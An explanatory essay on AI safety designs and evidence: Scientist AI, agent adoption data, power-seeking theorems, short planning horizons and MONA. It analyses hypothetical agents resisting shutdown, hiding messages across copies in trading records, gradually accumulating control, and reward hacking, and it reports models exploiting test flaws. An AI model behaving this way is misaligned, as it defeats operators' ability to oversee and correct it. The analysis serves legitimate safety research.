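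Nobody can list every possible theory, so both components rely on approximation. Bengio and colleagues suggest using generative flow networks, which learn to produce each candidate roughly in proportion to its weight instead of looking only for the best one. The world model would then generate artificial examples to train the inference machine. They compare this to Go, where the rules fit on a page but playing well takes a large network, which can learn from any number of simulated games. More computing power should bring the answers closer to the correct probabilities even without more data. But the programmers of a Go system know the rules, whereas Scientist AI has to learn the rules of the world from data. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such methods have generally done less well when the rules have to be learned.

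Scientist AI would also differ from a chatbot in how it treats human writing. If a 1950s advertisement claims that cigarettes are harmless, a language model learns to predict that sort of sentence. Scientist AI would record that a tobacco company made the claim, then consider possible explanations, such as that cigarettes are harmless or that the company wanted to sell them. A user could then ask whether cigarettes are harmless, rather than what an advertiser would write about them.

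Even an honest prediction can change what it predicts. Branwen notes that drivers who follow Google Maps change the traffic. If a trusted system forecasts a bank run, it may cause one, but if it forecasts that the bank will be fine, that might come true too. When both forecasts would be self-fulfilling, choosing between them means choosing what happens to the bank. One remedy in the 2025 paper is to ask the system what would happen if nobody saw its answer. The system would also keep no memory between questions, which makes it harder to pursue a plan across them.

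Bengio and colleagues propose Scientist AI as a guardrail for developers who build agents anyway. Before the agent acts, the guardrail estimates the chance that the action breaks at least one of several plausible readings of a safety rule, and blocks the action if that chance is too high. They say the guardrail has to be at least as capable as the agent, since a weaker one could miss the danger.

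They also acknowledge that someone could easily turn Scientist AI into part of an agent. A short program could repeatedly query it for what an agent would do next, carry out the answer and report what happened. The predictor would still have no goals, but the combined system would pursue whatever goal the program contained. Asking for a complete plan is also risky, for the reason Dai gave about Drexler's planning services. The paper therefore calls for laws and security measures alongside the technical work.

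### What LawZero has shown so far

Bengio is scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit that develops Scientist AI. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) present LawZero's main result from July 2026, a mathematical safety case, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They ask how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor when nobody is trying to make one.

The central requirement is *consequence-invariance*, which means that training must never favour one version of the predictor over another because of what would happen once people used it. Developers would train it on a fixed dataset and couldn't choose between saved versions by checking which had made the best forecasts after release.

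One of their examples is a number that moves left or right at each step, with odds that depend partly on the prediction. Starting from 0, a predictor that fully satisfied the condition couldn't steer the number towards +10 from both sides, because any pull towards +10 would require a matching pull towards −10. It could still steer the number back to 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on how many different futures look alike to the predictor.

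The main theorem sorts all possible predictors into bands according to their score on the training objective. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and *C* the most that training can multiply this share. Then, at every stage of training:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, to use invented numbers, the risk would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because the harms they consider would require either many coordinated underestimates of danger or very large ones. They expect *C* to be small because nothing in training rewards harm.

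The inequality is nearly trivial, so the safety case depends on whether *C* and *R* really are small. Coordinated errors are very unlikely if each error is a separate accident. But if training somehow produced a network with a goal of its own, that goal could coordinate thousands of answers, and *C* might be enormous. As a partial answer, the safety case requires the system to state the reasoning behind its more careful answers in ordinary language. Training penalises explanations whose probabilities are inconsistent, so a hidden goal should either appear in the explanations or lower the training score. Bengio and colleagues concede that a network might still hold beliefs it can't put into words.

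The theorem also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, agents built on top of the predictor, or groups of interacting predictors. It measures danger by what the evidence supports, so it offers no protection against a hazard for which the data contain no evidence.

The material published in July on building the system is mostly plans. The safety case specifies what the software that separates claims from observations must do, but doesn't provide a finished algorithm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the statement that accompanied the paper, only proposes experiments to test the assumptions. Later that month LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero described as essential for training and evaluating the core components at scale. The experimental support in the 2025 paper comes from earlier work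 in which fairly small networks generated causal theories about particular domains. None of this measures how accurate or safe a large Scientist AI would be.

LawZero also says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. This makes sense within the design, because the same training objective rewards accuracy and penalises the errors that deception would require. But the claim doesn't cover how much performance a company would lose by switching from ordinary training, where developers can reward any behaviour that works.

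### Designing and running a drug trial

Suppose a company wants to test a new blood-pressure drug on 600 patients and follow each for a year. The table below divides the work, including the earlier laboratory tests, into steps that need only an answer and steps where someone has to act. The costs are rough judgements.

| Step | Answer or action? | What is lost if people act |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a promising compound | Answer | Nothing beyond the time to read it |
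| Test it in the laboratory | Action | A lot of speed, if robots could do it |
| Design the trial | Answer | A few days of review |
| Get approval and patients' consent | Action | Little, since patients and regulators want a person to be responsible |
| Treat and examine patients | Action | Wages, and some human error |
| Respond to side effects | Both | Sometimes hours, which can matter |
| Analyse the results | Answer | Very little |
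| Decide whether to sell and prescribe the drug | Action | Some delay |

Scientist AI is best suited to designing the trial. In Bengio and colleagues' research cycle, the system looks for experiments that would best distinguish between competing theories, and people carry them out. Suppose two theories are equally likely, and at a high dose one predicts that 90% of patients will improve while the other predicts 10%. Treating one patient at that dose would remove, on average, about half of the uncertainty about which theory is right (0.53 of one bit). At a low dose, where both theories predict 50%, treating another patient would give the company no evidence about which is right.

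The most informative experiment may be unethical, because a dangerous dose can be very informative. Bengio and colleagues would use a second copy of the system to reject such designs. The outcome would still depend on people asking the right question. If the company asks which design is most likely to get the drug approved, an honest predictor might recommend leaving out frail patients, who suffer more side effects. The predictor has no stake in the approval, but the question directs its answer toward approval, as a goal would direct an agent's actions. A regulator could ask the same system what the drug would do to frail patients, but someone there would have to think of asking.

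Once the trial is running, human decisions add little time, and automating them wouldn't shorten the follow-up period. If human decisions take up three weeks of an 18-month trial, automating them perfectly would save about 4% of the total time. Branwen's argument about adaptive methods applies here too, since a trial that shifts patients between doses as results arrive can produce more information from the same number of people. But the system can recommend each shift and wait for a doctor to approve it, and a day's delay matters little when patients take weeks to respond.

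Side effects are harder to handle, because if a patient reacts badly at 3 a.m., a system that can only send a warning depends on someone being awake. The company could let the system pause the next dose automatically, a narrow power that people can define in advance. Even this needs care. The LawZero safety case assumes that doing nothing is the cautious choice, but suddenly stopping a treatment can also harm a patient.

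People would slow things down most in the laboratory. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes systems linked to automated laboratories that form hypotheses, run experiments, process the results and start again. If a round takes four hours, such a laboratory could complete six a day, but only one if a scientist has to approve each round and does so every morning. She could approve six at once, but the system would then lose the advantage Branwen has in mind, which is using the first result to choose the second experiment. A company in a hurry will probably want to let the laboratory run by itself. The company would then have an agent, and Scientist AI could help only as the guardrail that checks each experiment before the robots begin.

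## What kinds of AI system have developers built and customers chosen?

By late 2026, companies had used narrow AI systems, chatbots and agents side by side long enough to test some of these predictions. The results depend a lot on what counts as limited systems handling "most uses" of AI.

Suppose a shipping company has 1,000 jobs for AI this month. Of these, 950 are routine, such as translating customs forms, and worth $100 each. Another 49 are harder, such as finding out why a port keeps losing containers, and worth $2,000 each. The last job is to design a booking service that could win over most of a rival's customers. A handful of narrow programs might do all the routine work. That would be 95% of the jobs but only about half the value, even before counting the booking service, and it wouldn't help the company beat its rival.

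Carlsmith's premise about incentives could be true in this example, because the company would still pay a lot for a system that did the other 5%. So it matters whether limited systems can do most tasks by number, most tasks by value, or the tasks that determine which competitors win.

### Specialists against general models

One of specialised AI's biggest successes is predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds up, and its shape largely determines what it does. Every two years, the organisers of a contest called CASP give teams the amino-acid sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) reports that in the 2020 contest, DeepMind's AlphaFold had a median error of 0.96 ångströms along the protein's backbone, which is less than the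 width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms.

The contest included only specialised systems, with no general-purpose chatbots. But it shows that a system can be extremely useful to biologists without making plans or having any information about people. Protein structure prediction suits a specialised system unusually well because the input always has the same form and biologists had already measured more than 100,000 structures for AlphaFold to learn from. A general model can also run AlphaFold as a tool, which is probably more sensible than predicting structures itself.

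A general model has outscored a specialised one on a medical test. Med-PaLM 2, which Google had trained further on medical material, scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori et al., 2023) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 90.2% with no extra medical training. For each question, a program showed GPT-4 similar practice questions, with worked reasoning that GPT-4 had written earlier. The program then asked the question several times, reordering the answer options each time, and took the most common choice.

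Specialisation may still be useful despite this result. Med-PaLM 2 was built from a different general model, so GPT-4 may have scored higher because it was the stronger model to begin with. The practice questions in GPT-4's instructions were also medical, which gave it some specialised help. And exam scores are weak evidence of how well either system would treat a patient.

Specialised models trained from scratch are still hard to make profitable. A leading general model costs a huge amount to train, but its developer can spread that cost over thousands of uses and adapt the model cheaply to each one. The developer of a specialised model has to recover the whole cost from one field, and the next general model may overtake the specialised one before that happens.

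Smaller models cost less to run, so a company that translates ten million customs forms a year has good reason to use the smallest one that does the job well. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, Belcak and colleagues (2025) estimated that small specialised models could handle between 40% and 70% of the calls that three open-source agent programs make to a large language model, depending on the program. These estimates count all calls equally, regardless of what each contributes. The remaining calls are likely to include the difficult planning, so a company could replace most of the calls and still have the same large model doing that planning.

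Companies already combine general models with safety classifiers, which are narrow programs that check for dangerous requests or answers and can block them. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), a test of AI agents on expert work in eleven fields, notes that safety classifiers lowered the overall scores of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The general models in the test also had different strengths. Opus 5.5 led in chip design, hardware design and financial trading, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led in biology and software engineering. Astra did best in materials science and in work on improving AI. A customer might therefore choose a different model for each field, which looks a bit like Drexler's market of services, except that each model could also attempt all the other jobs.

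### Advice, finished work and action

The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people about AI use in their organisations in May and June 2026 (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). Among respondents from organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% said they were scaling AI agents beyond experiments and pilot projects, up from 27% a year earlier. The share stayed at 22% among smaller organisations.

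McKinsey counts a system as an agent if it uses a foundation model, acts in the real world, and can plan and carry out several steps by itself. This definition is close to what Carlsmith means by agentic planning, but it does not include strategic awareness.

The 40% figure also includes organisations that use agents in only one part of their business. At most 12% of all respondents reported scaled agents in any one function, such as IT or marketing. In McKinsey's question about scaling across the whole organisation, 47% of respondents said they were scaling chatbots and about 20% said they were scaling agents. This comparison only roughly separates systems that advise from systems that act, since some chatbots can also act.

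Older data on individual users point in the same direction. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) classified messages by what the user wanted. About 49% asked for information or advice, and 40% asked ChatGPT to produce something, such as an email or code. The other 11% mostly expressed a feeling or made conversation. Even when ChatGPT writes an email, the user usually decides whether to send it, so most of this use fits Karnofsky's idea of a tool quite well.

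This does not show a settled preference for advice, because in mid-2025 agents were still unreliable and many people had never had a good one to try. Branwen predicts that customers will choose results over advice once agents work.

AI companies seem to agree with Branwen. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to become an assistant that gets things done for its users, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*, and Meta launched an agent called Muse in September 2026. OpenAI also built a test of everyday tasks, such as shopping and finding a kindergarten, on which GPT-5.2 (December 2025) scored 49.3% and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) scored 80%. OpenAI designed and ran this test itself, but its effort to measure these tasks suggests that it hopes to sell a product that can do them.

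Drexler predicted that AI services would build other services, and McKinsey's survey partly supports him. In the survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided not to buy some software because it could build the same thing with coding agents. Someone who needs a narrow program can now often get one made cheaply, but the builder is usually a general model rather than the group of specialised services that Drexler pictured.

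### How long a task can an agent finish?

The best-known evidence that agents are becoming more capable comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks, mostly in software, and times the ones who succeed. It then has an AI agent attempt each task, usually six times, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. The agent's *50% time horizon* is the task length, measured in human time, at which its predicted chance of success is 50%.

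METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the first version of GPT-4, from March 2023, at 3.5 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. METR later corrected a mistake that affected its estimates, so these January figures aren't exact. In May 2026 it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more. The increase from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours is about eight doublings in roughly three years.

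METR warns that the estimates it publishes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* are unreliable above 16 hours. In the January version of the test, only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. METR therefore can't tell from the test whether a very capable model has a horizon of 20 hours or 100. Cheating makes horizons even harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model had exploited flaws in the test.

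The name "time horizon" is also misleading. A model with a 16-hour horizon may work for less than 16 hours, since agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The number doesn't measure how far ahead the model plans or whether distant results affect its choices. A calculation could take a person two days without involving any decision about the future.

Reliability matters at least as much for delegation. On an older version of the test, Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of almost five hours but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to METR's comments in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*. If a job consists of ten 27-minute tasks that must all go right, and failures are independent and nobody corrects them, the agent will complete the job about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰).

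Someone who checks the work after each task could greatly raise an agent's chance of completing the whole job. Customers therefore have a commercial reason to keep tasks bounded and people involved, even if they never think about power-seeking. But this reason weakens as agents improve. At 99% reliability per task, the same agent would complete the whole job about 90% of the time with no one checking.

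### Most tasks by number and by value

The claim about numbers has fairly good support. People often ask AI for information, text or a routine step in a larger process, and none of these seems to need a strategically aware planner. The usage data can't give an exact share of these requests, because the amount of work per ChatGPT message varies. One person may send twenty messages about a single letter.

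The evidence on value is much weaker. In McKinsey's survey, 37% of respondents said AI had contributed to their organisation's earnings, about the same share as in 2025, even though more large organisations were scaling agents. This might suggest that agents were not yet transforming profits, but McKinsey asked only whether AI had contributed at all, so an organisation whose gain grew from 1% to 10% of earnings would count the same in both years.

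Survey respondents most often reported cost savings from AI in supply chains, service operations and manufacturing, but they most often reported using agents at scale in IT, knowledge management and software engineering. This suggests that much of the current saving may come from AI tools other than agents, such as demand forecasting. The evidence is weak, because the survey doesn't show which tool produced a saving or how large the saving was in dollars.

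The organisations that reported the greatest benefits from AI were more likely to be scaling both specialised tools and agents. About 6% of respondents attributed at least 5% of earnings to AI and described its effect as significant. In this group, 44% were scaling specialised AI tools, compared with 24% of other respondents. For agents other than coding agents, the shares were 40% and 15%. Respondents in this group were also more likely to say that their organisation had decided when a person must check a model's output. These organisations may have done well for reasons that had little to do with AI, so the survey doesn't show that agents caused their success.

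Kan and colleagues, who write for the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come mainly from fields such as chip design and finance, rather than from across the economy. They think these fields can earn a high return from the most capable models. If they're right, limited systems could do most AI tasks and still bring in less than half of the revenue.

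This is a forecast, and their test doesn't establish it. The best model scored just 12%, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law, so a lot of difficult work remains. But the test deliberately uses very hard tasks, and its results don't show that general models can do only 12% of valuable work or that a specialist could do the rest.

### The tasks that decide competition

Few tasks matter more to an AI company's competitiveness than building its next model, and OpenAI's researchers seem to find agents very useful for this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher's daily use of coding agents in October would have cost a customer $2,400, 62% more than in September. In a survey, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep the best coding agents for three months. When a separate question asked about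 staff instead, the median answer was 40%.

People don't always do what they say in a survey, and OpenAI's researchers may be unusually keen on the company's products. Still, 40% of a research team is a lot to give up. If companies could get the same benefit from a system that only answered questions, it's hard to see why the researchers would value agents so highly.

Their agents still fail often. From March to October, the estimated share of research tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. OpenAI says people remain central to the process.

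These numbers are much lower than one might expect from METR's time horizons. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real work at OpenAI and Google is messier than the tasks in METR's test, and that people who extrapolate from the test greatly overestimate what agents can do. OpenAI's figures support him on the size of the gap. An agent that succeeds on 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks has a horizon of perhaps a few hours on this kind of work, far below the 16 hours that METR reported for Mythos Preview. But the success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

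METR found a similar gap in a November 2026 update that added tasks requiring more judgement (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). In one task, AI models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Choosing a research direction probably takes similar judgement, and that choice can matter more to a company than how fast it writes code.

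Even so, agents that can't choose a good direction may help a company pull ahead by doing the rest of the work faster. METR sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks to estimate how much AI was speeding up its progress. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), the researchers concluded that progress on well-specified tests was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. If that pace lasted a year, a rival still moving at the old speed would fall a year of ordinary progress behind.

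Outsiders can't easily check this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Progress on well-specified tests may also overstate progress on work where success is harder to measure.

The evidence therefore gives little support to the claim that limited systems can handle the tasks that decide competition. It doesn't refute the claim either, because neither company has compared its agents with the best limited alternative. Some of the work that agents do well, such as watching a training run for faults, is the sort of bounded task that Drexler would give to a service. Researchers could test the claim by giving some research teams general agents and others a set of narrow tools with a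 person approving each step, then comparing how much the teams achieved. In its survey, OpenAI asked researchers to choose between agents and colleagues, not between agents and narrow tools.

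## Does a short planning horizon remove the reasons to seek power?

Companies are already selling agents, so a safeguard that works on agents would be especially useful. One candidate is a short planning horizon. A system with a short horizon would have little reason to seek power, just as someone who leaves her job on Friday has little reason to spend the week trying to get promoted.

### Paying now for power later

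The downsides of seeking power usually come before the benefits. To get more computers, for example, a system has to spend time finding them, then either pay for them or risk getting caught stealing them, all while neglecting its task. The benefits, once they come, may last a long time.

Researchers describe an agent's patience with a *discount factor*, γ (gamma). A reward one step away counts γ times as much as the same reward now, a reward two steps away counts γ² times as much, and so on. A reward seven steps away counts for slightly less than half its full value if γ is 0.9, and for less than 1% if γ is 0.5.

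Suppose an agent can pay a cost *c* now to gain *b* at every step from the next step on. It values those gains at:

*b*γ + *b*γ² + *b*γ³ + … = *b*γ/(1 − γ)

The agent accepts the trade if the discounted value of its future gains exceeds *c*, which happens when γ is greater than *c*/(*b* + *c*). With *b* = 1 and *c* = 5, the threshold is 5/6. An agent with γ = 0.5 values all the future gains together at 1, so it declines. An agent with γ = 0.9 values them at 9, so it accepts. But the more patient agent would still decline if the gains started only at the seventh step, because it would then value them at about 4.8.

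This supports the case for short horizons, but the threshold also depends on how capable the agent is. If greater skill cuts *c* to 0.5, the threshold falls to 1/3, and the agent with γ = 0.5 accepts too, though it is no more patient than before. A larger gain also lowers the threshold. If the cost stays at 5 and the gain rises to 20 per step, the threshold is 1/5. A developer who found that γ = 0.5 was safe for one model would therefore have to check again for the next.

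With a discount factor of γ = 0, a system gives no weight to later gains, however large they are or however little it must give up to get them. But it also can't do much planning, since it would never accept a loss now for a gain later.

The length of a step matters as well. With γ = 0.99, a reward loses half its value for about every 69 steps of delay. That is about ten weeks for a system that takes one step a day, but about seven seconds for a system that takes ten steps a second.

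### What the power-seeking theorems prove

One of the best-known attempts to prove that power helps with most goals also uses γ. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, represent the world as a set of states that an agent moves between. A *reward function* assigns a reward to each state. The agent's power in a state is roughly how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

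power(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [*V*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*(*s*, γ) is the largest discounted total reward the agent could get starting from state *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent can't change where it already is. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Their main example is a junction with three exits. One leads to shutdown, where the agent stays forever. The exit on the right leads to a room with two spots, and the agent can stay in either. The room on the left also has two spots, but the agent can stay in only one and has to leave the other immediately. Anything the agent could do on the left has an equivalent on the right, where it also has an extra option.

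Turner and colleagues prove that most reward functions favour going right over going left. "Most" here means that if you shuffle any reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions will favour right as favour left.

On this small map, the chance that each exit is the best choice also depends on how patient the agent is. The chances below assume that each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1.

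| Exit | γ = 0 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 33% | 47% |
| Left | 33% | 29% |
| Shutdown | 33% | 24% |

At γ = 0, only the reward in the state just beyond each exit matters, so all three exits are equally likely to be best. At γ = 1, only the rewards in states where the agent can stay matter, so the exit to the room with the most spots is most often best. The effect is larger in a larger world. If the room on the right had 1,000 spots, shutdown would be best for about one reward function in a thousand at γ = 1, but for one in three at γ = 0.

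The comparison between right and left holds for every γ, though at γ = 0 the two can tie. But it requires the options on the two sides to match step for step, a condition Turner and colleagues acknowledge is hard to satisfy. If the agent had to walk down a long corridor to reach the room on the right, the options would no longer match, and the theorem wouldn't settle which side an impatient agent should prefer.

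Their more widely applicable results are about agents that maximise their average reward over an endless future (γ = 1). The corridor doesn't matter to these agents, because no finite delay affects that average. They tend to avoid shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it best to stay alive, because dying leads to a single "game over" state while surviving leaves thousands of possibilities open.

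Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents with γ close to 1 would also tend to gather resources at the expense of everyone else, but they don't prove it. So the results that come closest to describing a takeover assume very patient agents. This fits the idea that a short horizon helps, but it doesn't show how short the horizon has to be. The theorems also describe perfect choices in a finite, fully observable world, and trained systems rarely choose perfectly.

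### Thorstad's objections

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) makes five objections to such theorems. None depends on the discount factor γ, so they apply even to a perfectly patient agent.

One objection is that the theorems are about keeping options open, which an agent can do without disempowering anyone. On Turner's definition, an agent could even seek power by shutting itself down, if it wanted shutdown most. Thorstad also cites an argument by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options, because it would leave the agent with fewer others to interact with.

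Counting reward functions is also a strange way to predict behaviour, since designers don't choose them at random. Thorstad imagines someone who could help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. If we shuffled the moral values of these actions, most shuffles would favour one of the other actions over helping her, but this is no reason to expect a fairly decent person to harm her. He complains that the theorems similarly leave out moral understanding and motivation. He also finds it odd to assume that a system is clever enough to defeat humanity and then model it with simple reinforcement learning.

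His remaining objection is that the danger might have an easy fix. Suppose developers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge, inescapable network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep. Dreamland offers more options than either room, so the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If real agents would go, developers can make them harmless this way. If they wouldn't, because they would realise that one sheep-counting state is much like another, then counting states is also weak evidence about whether they would avoid shutdown.

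This is a strong objection to counting states. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate it by noting that designers usually try to choose a good reward function, though they add that this may be hard. But the discounting example doesn't count states or reward functions. It concerns one agent with one goal, which has a reason to gain power whenever power is useful enough and easy enough to gain. The objection that applies here is Thorstad's. He uses the example of robbing a bank to argue that a useful means can conflict with other things an agent cares about.

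In his 2026 paper, Thorstad describes what it would take to override those other concerns. A system that slightly overvalues green tea is misaligned but harmless. A dangerous system would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or want something so much that the amount it could realistically get would outweigh the harm. A short horizon makes the second condition harder to meet, because an agent can get much less of anything by this evening than over the next million years.

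An older theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares also assumes a patient agent. In their model, which Thorstad sets out in detail, the agent moves resources between regions of the universe and adds up the value of the results over time without discounting. If it doesn't care about a region, it will strip that region of its resources whenever this helps it elsewhere. If it values the region only up to some limit, it will still do so when the gain elsewhere exceeds that limit. Thorstad replies that designers could give a large weight to the region where people live. A short horizon could help even if they got the weight wrong, as long as stripping the region took longer than the agent's horizon.

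### Would a short-term goal ever reward a takeover?

The AI researcher Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that an AI system needs long-term goals for power-seeking to make it dangerous. For example, someone who mainly wants to win the timed chess game she is playing shouldn't use that time to gather resources for improving her chess. Grace adds that people often have goals for the next few years but rarely for the next century, so developers may have little commercial reason to build systems with very long-term goals. She thinks it is unclear whether training for fairly short-term goals would produce very long-term ones anyway.

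Grace also doubts that useful systems have to pursue their goals to extremes. A simple thermostat turns the heating on and off, a cleverer one might also control the windows, and one that took every good opportunity to keep a room at 68°F (20°C) might eventually build a vast mining empire. Most customers would be happy with a system that did far less. She imagines an AI system that behaves like someone trying to make Walmart profitable. It forecasts demand and plans strategy, but it doesn't invent nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains, because its designers never gave it that pattern of behaviour.

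Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, reply that a goal doesn't have to be very long-term to be dangerous. If an AI system could take over the world within a year, then taking over could be the most natural way to achieve a goal for the next few years. They think a year is probably an overestimate of the time a takeover would need.

This seems right if a takeover could be that fast. An ordinary business plan covers several years, which would be long enough, so it doesn't help much that few customers care about the next century. But Grace gives some reason to doubt that a takeover could happen so quickly. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. A system only somewhat smarter than a person might therefore need a long time to gain much power by itself.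 Jenner and Treutlein expect developers to keep building more capable systems, though, and a horizon too short for one system to gain power could be long enough for its successor.

Jenner and Treutlein also disagree with Grace about extreme methods. They accept that a system could drive a car without doing anything alarming, but people will also want things that humanity has so far failed to achieve, such as preventing every disease. A system that could reliably do this would almost have to find strange new methods, and they expect most of those to involve steps like acquiring resources or manipulating people. A short deadline might make this worse. Ordinary research may be enough to find a cure within ten years, but if someone asks for one by next month, the only plans with any chance of success may be drastic, though a well-designed system could just tell her that it can't be done.

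*Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments*, another online reply, agrees that short-sighted systems would be much easier to control, but predicts that they will lose their short-sightedness as they modify themselves. For example, a system might learn to value money because it helps with today's task, and money could gradually become a lasting goal in itself.

A system that cared only about today would have no obvious reason to rewrite itself for the sake of tomorrow. The worry that it would do so makes more sense if the system was never purely short-sighted. Even a weak preference about next year would give it a reason to strengthen that preference, and its short-term goals might give it little reason not to. The author also points out that even if most powerful agents had no interest in the distant future, a few exceptions could still try to take control of it.

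### Three kinds of short-sightedness

People use "myopic" for at least three properties. A power company could give any of them to an AI agent that trades electricity.

An agent has a *short-term objective* if it cares only about, say, today's profit. The discounting example describes this kind of objective, which directly weakens the motive to gain power.

A *short training episode* affects the motive to seek power only indirectly. In reinforcement learning, developers usually divide training into episodes and score the agent on each one. If every episode lasts one simulated day, events after that day never raise the agent's score. The agent may learn to care only about that day's profit, but it could also learn to care about profit in general, because the two goals can lead to the same behaviour within a one-day episode.

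With a *limit on running time*, the company stops the agent at midnight and starts a fresh copy in the morning. This restricts what one copy can do without changing its goals. People write wills because they care about what happens after they die, and an agent could likewise spend its last hour arranging for something to happen next month.

Speed weakens all of these limits. An agent that works 100 times as fast as a human trader can do about 17 hours of human work in ten minutes. A thousand copies working in parallel could do about eight years of one person's full-time work in that time, if the work divides up neatly. But many kinds of power can't be gained faster in this way. Building a power station takes years, and regulators may take months to approve a merger. A one-day limit therefore gives much more protection against an agent that would need to build factories than against one that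 could break into other companies' computers.

Some harmful actions bring immediate reward, so even a discount factor of zero (γ = 0) doesn't rule them out. If disabling a rival's power station would raise prices at once, an agent that maximised only its immediate profit would have a reason to do it. If it could edit the record of its profits, it might not need to trade at all. Such an agent could do serious damage, but it would have no reason to keep its power once the reward stopped.

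A short-term objective can also give an agent a reason to resist correction. A trading agent that cares about today's profit stands to lose most of a day's trading if an engineer switches it off at 10 a.m. It wouldn't give up more than that to stay on, which is reassuring if resisting would require a large sacrifice. But it might have to give up very little if it could block the engineer's access with one command.

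Short-sighted agents are also harder to deter. Suppose a harmful action earns 2 now but brings a penalty of 5 at the next step. An agent with γ = 0.9 counts the penalty as 4.5 and refrains, but an agent with γ = 0.1 counts it as 0.5 and goes ahead. Grace notes that even particularly evil people mostly avoid doing anything too objectionable, because it isn't in their interests. That incentive works badly on an agent that gives little weight to the future. Patience can also make an agent more careful with things it can't replace. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. The robot tends to do better by not breaking the vase straight away, because breaking it would remove some of the robot's options.

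If the company limits only how long each copy runs, successive copies can carry out a year-long plan even though each runs for no more than a day. On Monday, a copy that cares about next year's profits could open an account at another firm and leave a note about it. Tuesday's copy, which has the same goal, could read the note and move some money into the account. The company could make this harder by deleting the notes every night, but a copy might still hide information in ordinary trading records.

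If each copy cared only about its own day, this plan would stop at the first step that reduced that day's profit, because Monday's copy would gain nothing from Tuesday's success. But power could still build up through steps that each increase that day's profit. One copy might ask for permission to trade without approval, and a later one for control of the company's batteries. After a few months the agent could have far more control than anyone intended, even though no copy had planned past midnight. An engineer could probably take that control back fairly easily, since each copy would be defending only one day's profit. But she would first have to notice the problem, and she could miss it because each request would have looked reasonable when it was made.

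## Can developers train short-sighted systems that remain useful?

An agent that cared only about today's profit would never pay to service a battery that will fail next week. A lot of useful work also has to be done now for a later benefit, so a developer who simply trains a system to be short-sighted will often end up with one that nobody wants.

The most developed answer to this problem is myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in *MONA* (2025). It is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a high reward through behaviour the designers would reject if they understood it. Some hacks take a single step, as when a chatbot flatters the user to get a good rating. A multi-step hack needs at least two steps that raise the reward only in combination, such as disabling a sensor and then doing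 what the sensor would have detected. Multi-step hacks are usually harder to spot because the early steps can look harmless.

### A forecast in place of the future

Ordinary reinforcement learning (RL) favours the action with the highest expected value of:

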